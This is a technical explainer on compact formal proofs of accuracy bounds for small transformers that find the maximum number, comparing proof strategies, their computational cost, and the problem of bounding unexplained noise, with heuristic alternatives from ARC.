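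There are about 179,000 cases, one for each possible combination of m, q, t′ and c, given that neither q nor t′ can exceed m. That is about 94 times fewer than the 16.8 million sequences, and the total saving is far larger. (Gross's February 2024 slides give 1,048,576 cases, which is 4 × 64³ and includes impossible combinations.)

At this size, most of the reduction in computation comes from caching results for reuse. C computes the five tables once instead of multiplying the matrices again for each sequence. It also stores intermediate results, such as the direct path's worst contribution for each pair of m and q. Each case then needs only a softmax over K numbers and a short sum. The running time grows as v³K², where v is the vocabulary size, so it is polynomial in the sequence length rather than exponential, as it is for brute force.

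### The bound for four numbers

The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 0.9531 on average across the 151 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. It takes about 2^25 (34 million) FLOPs, compared with the 2^47 that Gross and colleagues estimate for brute force. The tightness is about 0.95. The bound is 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy, which amounts to roughly 770,000 sequences that an average network gets right but the proof cannot confirm.

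The brute-force estimate of 2^47 FLOPs looks too high. It implies over 8 million operations per sequence, but counting the multiplications and additions in one run of this small network gives around 70,000. That count puts brute force at about 2^40 FLOPs in total. The cubic proof would still be more than 30,000 times shorter, so the conclusion holds with either figure.

Readers may see higher bounds for the same proof elsewhere. Gross's February slides give 98.4% for a single network. The 0.9531 comes from the final version of the paper, which Gross and colleagues revised 13 times between June and December 2024.

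### Longer inputs

The team then trained 604 more networks, 151 in each of four new settings, and reused the same proof strategies. For these settings they could only estimate the true accuracy, using importance sampling, which draws some kinds of input more often and then corrects for the imbalance.

| Numbers in the input | Vocabulary | Average accuracy | Cubic bound | FLOPs, cubic proof | FLOPs, brute force |
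|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 99.92% | 95.3% | 2^25 | 2^47 |
| 5 | 64 | 99.90% | 94.1% | 2^26 | 2^54 |
| 10 | 64 | 99.88% | 91.4% | 2^28 | 2^86 |
| 10 | 128 | 99.72% | 88.2% | 2^31 | 2^96 |
| 20 | 64 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 2^29 | 2^148 |

The bounds for 5, 10 and 20 numbers with the original vocabulary each took under two minutes to compute. Going from 4 numbers to 20 makes the cubic proof about 16 times longer and the brute-force proof about 2^101 times longer. Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force for 20 numbers would take about 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

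For 20 numbers, the proof provides a guarantee that nobody could get by exhaustive testing. The guarantee is 88.4%, though sampling suggests it could be as high as about 99.5%. It also varies more between networks than it does for four numbers, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points compared with 0.9.

The bound falls as the input gets longer, probably in part because near-ties become more common. The share of sequences that contain both the maximum and the number just below it is 1 − (63/64)^K, which rises from 6% for four numbers to 15% for ten and 27% for twenty. A longer input also allows more copies of the third token in each pure sequence, which makes the check harder to pass.

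Near-ties can't be the whole explanation, though. With ten numbers and a vocabulary of 128, their share drops to about 7.5%, but the bound is lower than with 64 tokens. Perhaps these networks separate neighbouring numbers less sharply because they represent twice as many tokens with vectors of the same length.

Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the computation needed for the cubic proof by eight. That hardly matters for a vocabulary of 128 tokens, but a language model may have around 50,000, and the cube of 50,000 is about 10^14, before taking the length of the sequence into account. A proof that needs less than cubic computation can't check every combination of maximum, last token and third token separately, so it has to use more of what is known about how the network allocates attention.

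## Shortening the proof further and what each step costs

To keep its running time below the cube of the vocabulary size, C can't check every possible third token for each pair of tokens, or all 64 possible answers for each pair. Gross and colleagues tried 100 strategies that stay within this limit. The crudest prove almost nothing, while the better ones use knowledge of the network to recover part of the lost accuracy.

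### One worst case for all the small tokens

The cubic proof checks each possible third token separately, but tokens far below the maximum get so little attention that the differences between them hardly matter. The shorter proofs therefore use a whole number g, called the gap, and treat all tokens at least g below the maximum as a single worst case.

For a maximum m and a last token q, C computes four numbers:

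- A is the smallest share of attention that m could get if every smaller token is at least g below it
- L is the lead that attending to m gives the right answer over its closest rival
- S is the most that attending to any of the small tokens could favour one answer over another
- r is the most that the direct path from q could favour one answer over another

Apart from a small allowance for positions, every wrong answer i then satisfies

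Δᵢ ≤ r − A·L + (1 − A)·S

If the right-hand side is negative, the network is correct on every sequence in the group. C uses A from the small token that attracts the most attention and S from the small token that does the most harm, even if these are different tokens.

In the network that the team studied closely, L is usually at least 7 and S is about 43. Suppose that all three of the other tokens are small, and that attention falls by a factor of 3.44 with each step down in size. The gap then has these effects:

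| Gap | Share of attention on the maximum | Lead of the right answer before the direct path | Sequences covered if every case uses this gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | −16.3 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.80 | −3.1 | 93.9% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 3.6 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 6.0 | 82.5% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 6.7 | 77.2% |

With a gap of 3, the group passes if the most harm the direct path can do is less than 3.6. A larger gap tolerates more harm from the direct path but covers fewer sequences, and C has to count the rest as wrong. The last column is very close to ((65 − g)/64)⁴, which can be used to estimate how much accuracy is lost with a gap of g.

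C can use a different gap for each combination of m, q and the number of tokens smaller than m. There are about 6,300 of these combinations, compared with 179,000 cases in the cubic proof. The proof includes the table of gaps but not the search for them. Gross and colleagues say a naive search takes longer than the brute-force proof. For the network they studied closely, most of the gaps they found were between 1 and 5, and using these gaps leaves out about 6.9% of sequences.

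They also sketched a way to recover some of the near-ties, using separate tables for tokens inside and outside the gap, but did not code it. Correcting a count in the paper's pseudocode may be an easier way to improve the bound. The pseudocode counts m − g small tokens, but there are m − g + 1, since 0 is also a token. The bound is still valid but lower than it needs to be. With a gap of 3 everywhere, the correction would raise it by about 4 percentage points, if the code behind the published results has the same error.

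### Bounding the direct path and the OV circuit separately

Computing r and S takes little work because each depends on only part of the input. For every pair of m and q, the cubic proof computes how much the direct path favours the worst wrong answer over m. The shorter proofs compute r once for each last token, as the difference between the largest and smallest entries in that token's row of the direct-path table. The direct path can't favour a wrong answer over the right one by more than r. S comes from the rows of the OV table in the same way.

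These limits are looser than the cubic proof's. The cubic proof already adds boosts to different wrong answers as if they supported the same one, but it at least measures each boost against the right answer. Without anything to compensate for the looser limits, the average bound across the 151 networks is 34.9%.

### The mean+diff trick

A simple piece of algebra doubles this bound. Suppose we want the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every combination of x, y and z. (Here g is a function, unrelated to the gap.) Minimizing f and g separately gives a valid lower limit, but the two minima may use different values of y. The mean+diff trick moves the part of f that depends on y into the other term. If F(y) is the average of f(x, y) over all x, then

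min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [F(y) + g(y, z)] + min [f(x, y) − F(y)]

Each minimum on the right involves only two variables. For example, let y be 1 or 2, and let f and g take these values:

| | f(x, y) | F(y) | g(y, z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 10 or 11 |
| y = 2 | 10 or 11 | 10.5 | 0 or 1 |

The true minimum of the sum is 10, for either value of y. Minimizing f and g separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, because it takes f from the first row and g from the second. With the trick, F + g is at least 10.5 and f − F is at least −0.5, so the lower bound is 10, which equals the true minimum.

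The inequality holds for any choice of F, since the right-hand side adds and subtracts the same quantity. But it only helps if f varies much more with y than with x. For example, f might be 0 or 20 at y = 1, depending on x, and always 0 at y = 2, while g is 10 at y = 1 and 0 at y = 2. Minimizing f and g separately then gives the correct answer, 0, while the trick gives −10.

The proof requires the largest possible advantage of a wrong answer, so C uses the same inequality with maxima and the sign reversed. The shared variable y is the wrong answer, x is the last token and z is the maximum token. C averages the direct path over all last tokens and adds this average to the OV circuit's contribution for each answer. It then takes a separate worst case only for each last token's deviation from the average. C also averages attention to the maximum token across last tokens.

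This works because the direct path is mostly a general bias toward large answers, which is similar for every last token. The average bound rises from 34.9% to 70.2%, while the estimated length stays at about 2^21 FLOPs. Gross and colleagues point out that the five tables use the same idea to separate tokens from positions.

The gain gets smaller for longer inputs. With 20 numbers, the trick raises the bound only from 48.6% to 56.1%.

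### Avoiding the full tables

At 2^21 FLOPs, or about two million, much of the work is now in multiplying out the QK, OV and direct-path tables rather than checking cases. This multiplication takes about 1.3 million operations by a direct count, and grows as v²d for a vocabulary of v tokens and vectors of length d. To shorten the proof further, C has to establish facts about these tables without computing all their entries.

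The QK circuit looks like a good candidate because it is close to rank one. C can compute the leading piece exactly and then bound the effect of the remainder. Adding the same amount to all the scores doesn't change the softmax, so the remainder matters only through the differences between entries in the same row. The largest such difference is the matrix's max row-diff.

A matrix's largest singular value gives one limit on how much two entries in a row can differ. Their difference equals the row multiplied by a vector with one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the difference is at most √2 times the largest singular value. Using this limit for the QK remainder gives an average bound of only 28.4%.

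The max row-diff trick is usually tighter for these networks. Suppose the matrix is a product AB. The difference between entries i and j in row r of the product is

Σₖ Aᵣₖ (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ)

so it is at most

Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| · (largest entry in row k of B − smallest entry in row k of B)

C reduces each row of B to a single number, its spread, and combines these spreads using the sizes of the entries in A. For the direct path, A is the 64 × 32 embedding matrix and B is the 32 × 64 unembedding matrix. C goes through each matrix about once, or 4,096 entries in total, while the full product would need 131,072 multiplications.

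The limit can be too high because each row of B may have its largest and smallest entries in different places. If A is the row (1, 1) and B has the rows (5, 0) and (0, 5), the product is (5, 5). Its entries are equal, but the trick gives a limit of 10 on their difference. The trick therefore works best after C has removed the large, structured parts of the matrices.

Gross and colleagues do this for the QK circuit by removing the first two pieces from each of the two embedding matrices in the product and the first piece from each of Q and K. Expanding the product gives 36 terms. In 35 of them at least one factor has rank one, so the whole term has rank one and is quick to compute. The trick is needed only for the remaining term, the product of the four leftover matrices. It gives a good bound there because, once the leading pieces are removed, no two tokens differ much along any one direction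 in the residual stream.

For the closely studied network, the limit on the QK remainder is 5.67. The network divides scores by √32 before softmax, which reduces this to about 1.0. Each step in token size adds about 1.24 to the divided score, so in the worst case the unexplained part of the QK circuit cancels less than one step, and a slightly larger gap between tokens makes up for it. The average bound falls only from 70.2% to 67.5%.

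### What each saving costs

The final version of the paper gives these averages for the 151 networks. The middle columns show how the computation needed to handle each table grows. Checking the cases takes additional computation, which grows as v³k² for the cubic proof and v²k² for the others, where k is the number of tokens in the input.

| Proof | QK circuit | Direct path | OV circuit | FLOPs | Average bound |
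|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | v²d | v²d | v²d | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | v²d | v²d | v²d | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic | v²d | v²d | v²d | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Low-rank QK, plain SVD | vd² | v²d | v²d | 2^22 | 28.4% |
| Low-rank QK | vd² | v²d | v²d | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Low-rank direct path, plain SVD | v²d | vd | v²d | 2^21 | 0.0003% |
| Low-rank direct path | v²d | vd | v²d | 2^21 | 63.3% |
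| Low-rank QK and direct path | vd² | vd | v²d | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| Quadratic QK | vd | v²d | v²d | 2^21 | 31.6% |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | vd | vd | v²d | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The best sub-cubic proof is about 16 times shorter than the cubic proof, but its accuracy bound is 25 points lower. Mean+diff, which uses the fact that the direct path is similar whatever the last token is, raises the bound by 35 points. For the QK circuit, replacing plain SVD with the row-diff trick raises it by 39 points.

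For the direct path, the choice of trick determines whether the bound is meaningful. The 0.0003% in the table corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. That matches the number of sequences that repeat a single number from 7 to 63, the range where the networks copy reliably. C handles sequences with only one distinct number using a separate, more exact calculation. Every group containing two different numbers seems to fail.

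The inequality with A, L, S and r shows why errors in the direct path do so much damage. An error in the QK circuit lowers A, but a larger gap can raise A again. An error in the direct path increases r, which the gap doesn't affect. Once r is larger than L, the group fails even if all the attention goes to the maximum.

In the quadratic proofs, C applies the row-diff trick repeatedly and never multiplies the leftover matrices together. The proofs are called quadratic because the computation grows as vd, a product of two sizes, which is also roughly how the number of weights grows. For the closely studied network, this raises the limit on the QK remainder from 5.67 to about 97, because the worst cases of the separate matrices compound. After the division by √32, that is as much as 14 steps in token size. If a gap of 3 had been enough before, C would now need a gap of about 17, which covers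 32% of sequences according to the formula above. The average bound for quadratic QK is 31.6%. The agreement is partly luck, since one figure is for a single network and the other is an average, but it shows that the accuracy is lost through the looser limit on the QK remainder.

In a model this small, the later savings are only theoretical. Every proof below the cubic one takes 2^21 or 2^22 FLOPs, and the low-rank QK proof takes slightly more than the sub-cubic proof it is meant to shorten. The vocabulary size v is only twice the vector length d, so replacing v²d with vd² saves a factor of 2 at most, and C also has to check the singular value decomposition. The savings would be real in a larger model. With v = 50,000 and d = 1,000, v²d is 2.5 trillion, vd² is 50 billion and vd is 50 million.

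The pattern is similar for longer inputs, with one surprise:

| Numbers in the input | Cubic | Sub-cubic | Low-rank QK and direct path | Quadratic QK and direct path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.3% | 70.2% | 61.0% | 28.3% |
| 10 | 91.4% | 67.4% | 62.5% | 39.0% |
| 20 | 88.4% | 56.1% | 52.6% | 32.1% |

The crudest proof does better with 10 numbers than with 4, although near-ties are more common in longer inputs. Perhaps networks that pick one number out of ten learn to separate neighbouring numbers more sharply, so a smaller increase in the gap is enough to offset an error of a given size.

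### How the team counts 102 strategies

The abstract of the paper mentions 102 proof strategies. Two of them are brute force and the cubic proof, and the other 100 are combinations of three choices:

- There are five ways to handle the direct path. Three use the row-diff trick, either alone or after subtracting an average or a leading singular piece. The other two multiply out the table.
- There are ten ways to handle the part of the QK circuit that the leading pieces leave out. Three cost vd, five cost vd² and two multiply out the table.
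- C can use mean+diff when it combines the circuits, or leave it out.

This gives 5 × 10 × 2 = 100. (One appendix includes an extra factor of 2 by mistake.) So most of the 102 strategies are combinations of the same options, and some exist only for comparison. For example, one of the direct-path options uses the largest spread in the table instead of each row's spread, so it can never give a better bound.

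Having all the combinations is still useful because each one is valid for every network, so anyone who wants a guarantee can run several and keep the highest result. The strategy that gives the highest bound is also a clue about the network. For instance, if subtracting an average improves the bound on the direct path, the token embeddings must share a component that affects the logits.

### The part that resisted

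In every row of the results table, the OV circuit takes v²d operations. Gross and colleagues found no way to get a useful bound on it without multiplying out its matrices. In the larger model imagined above, the quadratic proof would need tens of millions of operations for the QK circuit and the direct path, but still trillions for the OV circuit, so the proof as a whole would be hardly any shorter.

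The techniques that work for the direct path and the QK remainder don't carry over easily to the OV circuit. For those two parts, C only has to show that something is small. The OV circuit does the copying, so C has to show that in nearly every row of a 64 × 64 table, the entry for the token itself is larger than each of the other 63. No single piece of the table accounts for this. A perfect copying table would be the identity matrix, which has 64 equally important pieces, and the network has to approximate it with vectors of length 32.

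Such copying is possible even in two dimensions. Attending to a token produces a vector, and the logit for each answer measures how far that answer's column of the unembedding matrix extends in the vector's direction. Copying works if each token's own column extends furthest. If the columns were 64 points evenly spaced around a circle, each would be the furthest in its own direction, though only by a small margin. The paper attributes the failure to shorten this part of the proof at least partly to not understanding how the trained networks use their 32 dimensions to copy tokens.

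In the February 2024 slides, Gross lists a further proof called "Convex Hull on OV", with a target cost of v²k² + vd² and "WIP" (work in progress) in place of a bound. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them, and a point that is furthest in some direction lies on its boundary. A fast way to check this for all 64 columns might confirm the copying without computing the whole table. The final version of the paper, from December 2024, still describes the analysis as in progress and lists the OV circuit among the problems for future work.

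## Why small unexplained errors ruin the shortest proofs

The QK circuit is the best-understood part of the running example, but it still causes problems for the shortest proofs. Gross told Filan that keeping only the rank-one part of its table of attention scores probably improves the network's performance, so by the usual tests of faithfulness, the rest of the table has no important effect.

The quadratic proofs have to bound the remainder without multiplying its four matrices together, and the resulting bound is about 50 times too high. The paper calls such remainders structureless noise, meaning small terms with no known pattern whose combined effect is hard to bound without a lot of computation.

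### How the worst cases multiply

Each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum. In the running example, the sum has 32 terms, one for each dimension of the network's vectors. Suppose every term is 1 or −1. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the size of the total is typically about √32, or 5.7. If all the signs agree, the size is 32. A proof that uses only the sizes of the terms has to allow for a total of size 32.

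Combining four matrices takes three multiplications, so each entry of the final table is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. If each term is randomly 1 or −1, the size of the total is typically about √32,768, or 181. In the worst case, all the signs match and the size is 32,768, which is 181 times larger.

The leftover matrices in the closely studied network behave almost as if their entries had random signs. A matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures its overall size. After the team removed the leading pieces, the four matrices had norms of a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10. If everything in them lined up in the worst way, their product would have a norm of 1,932. Random signs would make it about 181 times smaller, or 10.7, which is close to the actual norm of about 12.

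The gap gets much worse in larger networks. With vectors of length 1,000, each multiplication widens the gap by a factor of about 32, so the gap is about 32,000 after three multiplications and 10^15 after ten. The slides from Topos Institute list suppressing this exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem.

### What the cheaper methods give

What the proof needs is the remainder's max row-diff. In the closely studied network, multiplying everything out gives 1.85. The average across the 151 networks is 1.99. In his February 2024 slides, Gross put "How???" under the figure of 1.85, because nothing about the four matrices explains why it is so small. Cheaper methods give these limits for the same network:

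| Method | Growth in computation | Limit on the difference | Equivalent steps in token size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | v²d | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row-diff trick with one multiplication left undone | vd² | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | vd² | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular value of each matrix | vd² | 43 | 6 |
| Row-diff trick at every multiplication | vd | 97 | 14 |
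| Frobenius norm of each matrix | vd | 2,732 | 390 |

The last column compares each limit with the rise in attention score from one token to the next. A limit of 390 steps is useless because there are only 64 tokens.

The two rows with singular values show where the accuracy is lost. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. The four leftover matrices can stretch a vector by factors of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. But a vector would be stretched that much only if it left each matrix pointing in exactly the direction that the next matrix stretches most. The real product stretches vectors by at most 7.6. Multiplying both figures by √2, as before, gives the limits of 43 and 10.7.

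The row-diff trick fails in the same way when C applies it at every multiplication. The separate bad cases don't occur together, but proving that would take a lot of computation.

### Proving that nothing is there

The leftovers look random, but this is hard to use because soundness requires C to return a valid limit for any weights. Four other matrices could have entries of the same sizes as the leftovers, but with signs arranged so that all the contributions add up instead of cancelling. A method that uses only the sizes can't distinguish these matrices from the trained ones, so its limit has to be high enough for both. To do better, C has to check how the entries of each matrix line up with those of the next, and the obvious way to do that is to multiply the matrices.

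Gross gave Filan a simpler example of the same problem. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular to each other. To establish how close a particular collection comes to this, one has to compare every pair, which takes about 1.25 billion comparisons for 50,000 vectors. Gross said that a faster method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless someone chooses the vectors in a systematic way that guarantees a limit on their overlap.

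Even checking every pair might not be enough. If 100 vectors each overlap with a given vector by up to 0.1, their combined effect is typically at most about 1, but could be 10. A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, requires the columns in every small group from a matrix to be jointly close to orthogonal. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (2012) proves that certifying this property is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can do it for every matrix unless P = NP. That result concerns the hardest matrices, which might not resemble the random-looking ones in a network, but *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) argues that certification is also hard on average.

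These results suggest that researchers are unlikely to find a fast, general test for the absence of structure. They don't show that the QK remainder is hard to bound, since multiplying out four matrices takes polynomial time. The quadratic proofs are just limited to less computation than that.

Gross compares the task to ruling out poisons. One can explain how a person grows by describing the processes that make the body grow, but proving that the person will grow also requires finding every poison that could kill them, including those lethal in tiny doses, and showing that nothing in the body acts like it. In this comparison, interpretability researchers spend most of their time on the growth processes and little on the poisons.

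Filan objected that other sciences don't meet this standard either. Neuroscientists who talk about finding Broca's area, a brain region involved in speech, don't prove that nothing else influences it. Gross agreed that this may be fine if the aim is to learn how a behaviour is possible, but said that showing a particular mechanism really produces the behaviour requires ruling out the alternatives. In the compact proofs so far, he said, essentially all the work goes into error terms.

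### Three kinds of noise

Some terms, probably including the leftover parts of the matrices Q and K, do nothing useful anywhere in the network. These leftover parts barely affect the answers, so removing them would hardly have reduced the training loss. Someone willing to change the network could try to suppress them.

Other terms are noise for one circuit but useful to another. The leftover parts of the embeddings are almost certainly an example. The QK circuit needs little more than each token's size, but the OV circuit reads the same embeddings and has to distinguish all 64 tokens to copy them, so deleting everything except size would ruin the copying. Gross's example of nearly orthogonal vectors is about this kind of noise. If many circuits share the same space, each one depends on the others' vectors having little overlap with its own.

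Other errors would matter individually but cancel for reasons nobody has found. In the networks that learn modular addition, the neurons approximate an integral by adding up boxes under a curve. Overestimates in some places offset underestimates in others, and Gross told Filan that he doesn't understand why the approximation is so good. He also suspects that the largest-number network has undiscovered "coincidences of random numbers" that limit how much its noise grows. Unlike noise that does nothing, these errors can't safely be replaced with other values of the same size, because the network's performance may depend on the cancellation.

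### Why nonlinearities make it worse

In the running example, C can always multiply out the matrices if the easily computed limits fail, and the result then applies to every input. Filan asked what was wrong with multiplying them out, and Gross agreed that it isn't so bad even for a large vocabulary. The 2.5 trillion multiplications estimated earlier for a larger model would take a modern graphics chip less than a second.

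This stops working when there is a nonlinear function between the matrices. With 32 ReLUs between two matrices, for example, the single product becomes up to 2^32 products (about 4.3 billion), one for each combination of active units. Gross said a proof has to consider all the ways the nonlinearities might interact, and agreed with Filan that this is basically equivalent to running the network on every input.

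Each kind of noise also becomes harder to handle:

- Useless noise can stop cancelling. Errors of 0.1 and −0.1 add up to zero, but if each goes through its own ReLU first, they become 0.1 and 0. Noise that used to average out now pushes the result in one direction.
- Noise from another circuit can block a signal. If a ReLU receives 1 from the circuit under study and −1.5 from another circuit, it outputs 0. In a linear layer, C could bound the two contributions separately and add the limits. Here, the effect of one depends on the other.
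- Errors that cancel with one set of active units may not cancel with another. A proof would need a reason for the cancellation that holds for every set of units the inputs can activate.

### Replacing the noise with random numbers

All this assumes that the leftovers are noise, so the team looked for structure they might have missed. The entries of each leftover matrix roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), as random numbers often do. This is weak evidence of noise, because rearranging the same numbers into an obvious pattern would not change their distribution.

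In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that a better test would be to replace the supposed noise with random numbers that have similar statistics and see how well the network performs. This wouldn't prove anything about the original network, but it would produce a network in which that part is known to be noise. Another reader compared the idea to causal scrubbing, a way of testing explanations by replacing a network's internal values with those from other inputs.

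The team had already run a similar test, but it measured the size of the remainder rather than the network's performance. They replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values 100 times and multiplied the matrices each time. The largest difference within a row of the product averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The trained network's value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher. The result was the same whether the random values came from the matrices' own entries or from a normal distribution. The sizes of the entries therefore can't account for the extra error, so their arrangement must contain some structure.

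One visible part of that structure is that the errors are larger when both the last token and the attended token are large. *Compact Proofs* suggests that the network can tolerate more noise there because a large maximum is usually further above the other tokens in the sequence. Consistent with this, only about 5% of sequences with a maximum of 60 also contain a 59, while about 26% of those with a maximum of 10 also contain a 9.

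The paper's explanation is more convincing than the forum reply's, though the team tested neither. The reply's reason is that training on uniformly random sequences puts far more weight on large maxima, and about half of all sequences do have a maximum of 54 or more. But that extra weight seems like a reason for training to reduce the noise among large tokens.

### Noise or ignorance

In the QK circuit, the apparently structureless noise seems to be mostly random rather than structure researchers haven't understood yet. The undiscovered structure raises the largest error from about 1.31 to 1.85, but the quadratic proof has to allow for an error of 97. A rough calculation for random matrices with entries of the same size gives a limit of about 70 for a typical row, and the worst row would be higher. Explaining all the remaining structure would therefore do little for the proof, unless the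 explanation also gave a way to bound the random part with less compute.

The team's early results on modular addition suggest the opposite. According to the forum reply, replacing the supposed noise with random numbers made the bounds drop steeply as the proofs got shorter, much as worst-case values do. If random values do almost as much damage as the worst ones, the original values were probably doing something useful. The reply calls this evidence very preliminary, but concludes that only a narrow range of explanations would leave noise that is truly structureless and still takes too much computation to bound. Gross similarly told Filan that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he looked closer and found that he hadn't understood what was going on.

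So a poor bound alone doesn't show whether the explanation is incomplete or the worst case is too pessimistic. Random replacement can help tell which. If the network performs as well with random numbers, a better explanation probably won't help much, and it makes more sense to weaken the guarantee or change the network. If performance drops, the explanation is missing something.

The team speculates that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up across layers. If so, a full explanation of the noise might be little more than a list of the numbers and a calculation showing that they cancel. In the February slides, Gross asks whether anyone would want such an explanation.

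## Choosing a weaker guarantee or a different network when the proof fails

When noise ruins a proof, one can change the network until a short proof works, accept a bound that is only very likely to be true, or settle for an estimate. The right choice depends mostly on how much rare failures matter and whether anyone might have designed the weights to deceive.

### Training the noise away

In March 2025, Gross told Filan that some projects were fine-tuning networks (training them a little further) to suppress noise that does nothing. The goal was networks that people can prove things about.

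The running example gives a rough idea of how much suppression this would take. The quadratic proof can only limit the QK remainder to 97, or 14 steps in token size. That limit is proportional to the size of each of the four leftover matrices, so halving every entry in all four would divide it by 16. The new limit would be about 6, which is less than one step and close to what the low-rank proof achieves with more computation.

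But the OV circuit needs the leftover parts of the embeddings to tell tokens apart, so fine-tuning could safely shrink only the leftovers of Q and K. These would have to shrink to a quarter of their size to have the same effect. They seem to do nothing useful, so shrinking them might reduce accuracy only a little.

The resulting theorem would be about the new network, so it would suit a developer who plans to release that network but would give no guarantee for a model already in use. It would also be a weaker measure of understanding, because fine-tuning removes the noise without anyone having explained it.

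Gross suggested derandomization for noise that other circuits need. This means replacing an arrangement that happens to work on average with a systematic one. For nearly perpendicular vectors in 256 dimensions, coding theory provides such an arrangement, made of 129 sets of 256 vectors. Vectors in the same set are exactly perpendicular, and any two from different sets have an overlap of either 1/16 or −1/16. If a network used these 33,024 vectors, C could compare each one with its entry in the known list instead of checking 545 million pairs.

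This would fix only part of the problem, because the small overlaps can still add up to as much as 6.25 for 100 vectors. Training would also have to limit how many vectors are active at once. And a trained network may benefit from giving related tokens similar vectors, which a fixed list would prevent.

### Checking a random sample of the noise

Someone who can't change the network could prove the structured part as before and check only randomly chosen entries of the remainder. Suppose a proof shows that the largest-number network is right on 70% of sequences, as long as no QK remainder entry for those sequences is larger than 1. The remainder is a table of 4,096 entries, one for each pair of last token and attended token.

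C first computes the 64 entries where a token attends to itself, because every sequence uses one of them. It then draws 300 of the other entries at random. Suppose none of the entries it computes is larger than 1. If more than 1% of the other entries were too large, the chance of missing them all would be below 0.99^300, or 4.9%. If at most 1% are too large, each of the three earlier tokens has at most a 1% chance of forming a bad pair with the last token, so bad pairs affect at most 3% of sequences. The conclusion is

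accuracy ≥ 70% − 3% = 67%, with 95% confidence

This holds for any weights, as long as they are fixed before C makes the draw. Soundness becomes probabilistic, with C returning a bound that is too high in fewer than 5% of runs.

With 64 tokens this is pointless, since multiplying out the whole table takes less work. But the number of draws doesn't depend on the size of the table, so with 50,000 tokens, 300 draws would support the same claim about 2.5 billion entries. C would also have to compute the 50,000 entries for tokens attending to themselves.

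The weakness is that 1% of 2.5 billion entries is still 25 million, and any of them could be dangerous. If the table had only one bad entry, C would have to check about 95% of the table to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The calculation also gets harder when different paths through the network share matrices. In the running example, the embedding matrix is part of the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path, so a token with an odd embedding could cause errors in all three. If two tables each cause errors on 1% of inputs and the errors are unrelated, both occur together on 0.01% of inputs. With a shared matrix, they could occur together on as many as 1%.

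C can avoid assuming anything about the relationship by adding up the percentages for all the paths. But a deep network has too many paths for this to work. If information can either pass through each layer's attention head or bypass it, seven layers give 128 paths. Allowing 1% for each adds up to 128%, which leaves no guarantee.

### Assuming that the noise is unrelated

A heuristic argument drops the guarantee altogether. Its basic rule is the presumption of independence, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022): treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For two quantities X and Y, the average of their product is

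E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how far they vary together. The presumption sets this term to zero by default.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating that probability directly would take around 10^18 random inputs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

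A proof that used just the three separate probabilities could only show that the probability of a catastrophe is at most 10^−6, because the conditions might always occur together. A heuristic estimate starts at 10^−18 and changes if someone finds a connection between the conditions. For example, if the first condition turns out to guarantee the second, the estimate rises to 10^−12.

In the running example, presuming independence gives an estimate for the largest difference within a row of the QK remainder of about 1.31, the average the team found with random numbers. The true figure is 1.85, so the estimate is too low, and a sound upper bound can never be too low. But the estimate is much closer to the true figure than the quadratic proof's bound of 97.

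The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded work on compact proofs while looking for an alternative. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which appeared alongside the first compact proofs paper, ARC welcomes the evidence that shorter proofs come from better explanations. But it calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, because a proof has to allow for every way that parts of a network could interact, including ways irrelevant to the behaviour in question.

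Its example is a neuron in an image network that detects curves and passes the result to a later neuron. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, one would have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron that cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers normally assume that no such neuron exists unless someone has found one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also produced a heuristic estimate for the largest-number network. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the results are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds are.

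### Surprise accounting

Proof length can't measure how good an explanation is when there is no proof. ARC replaces it with surprise accounting, which counts, in bits, how many facts had to turn out a particular way for the explanation to hold and how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation. An event of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit.

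The worked example in the Alignment Research Center's post is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. It outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If nothing is known about the circuit, each of these outputs has a probability of ½, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Successive explanations reduce it:

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
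|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

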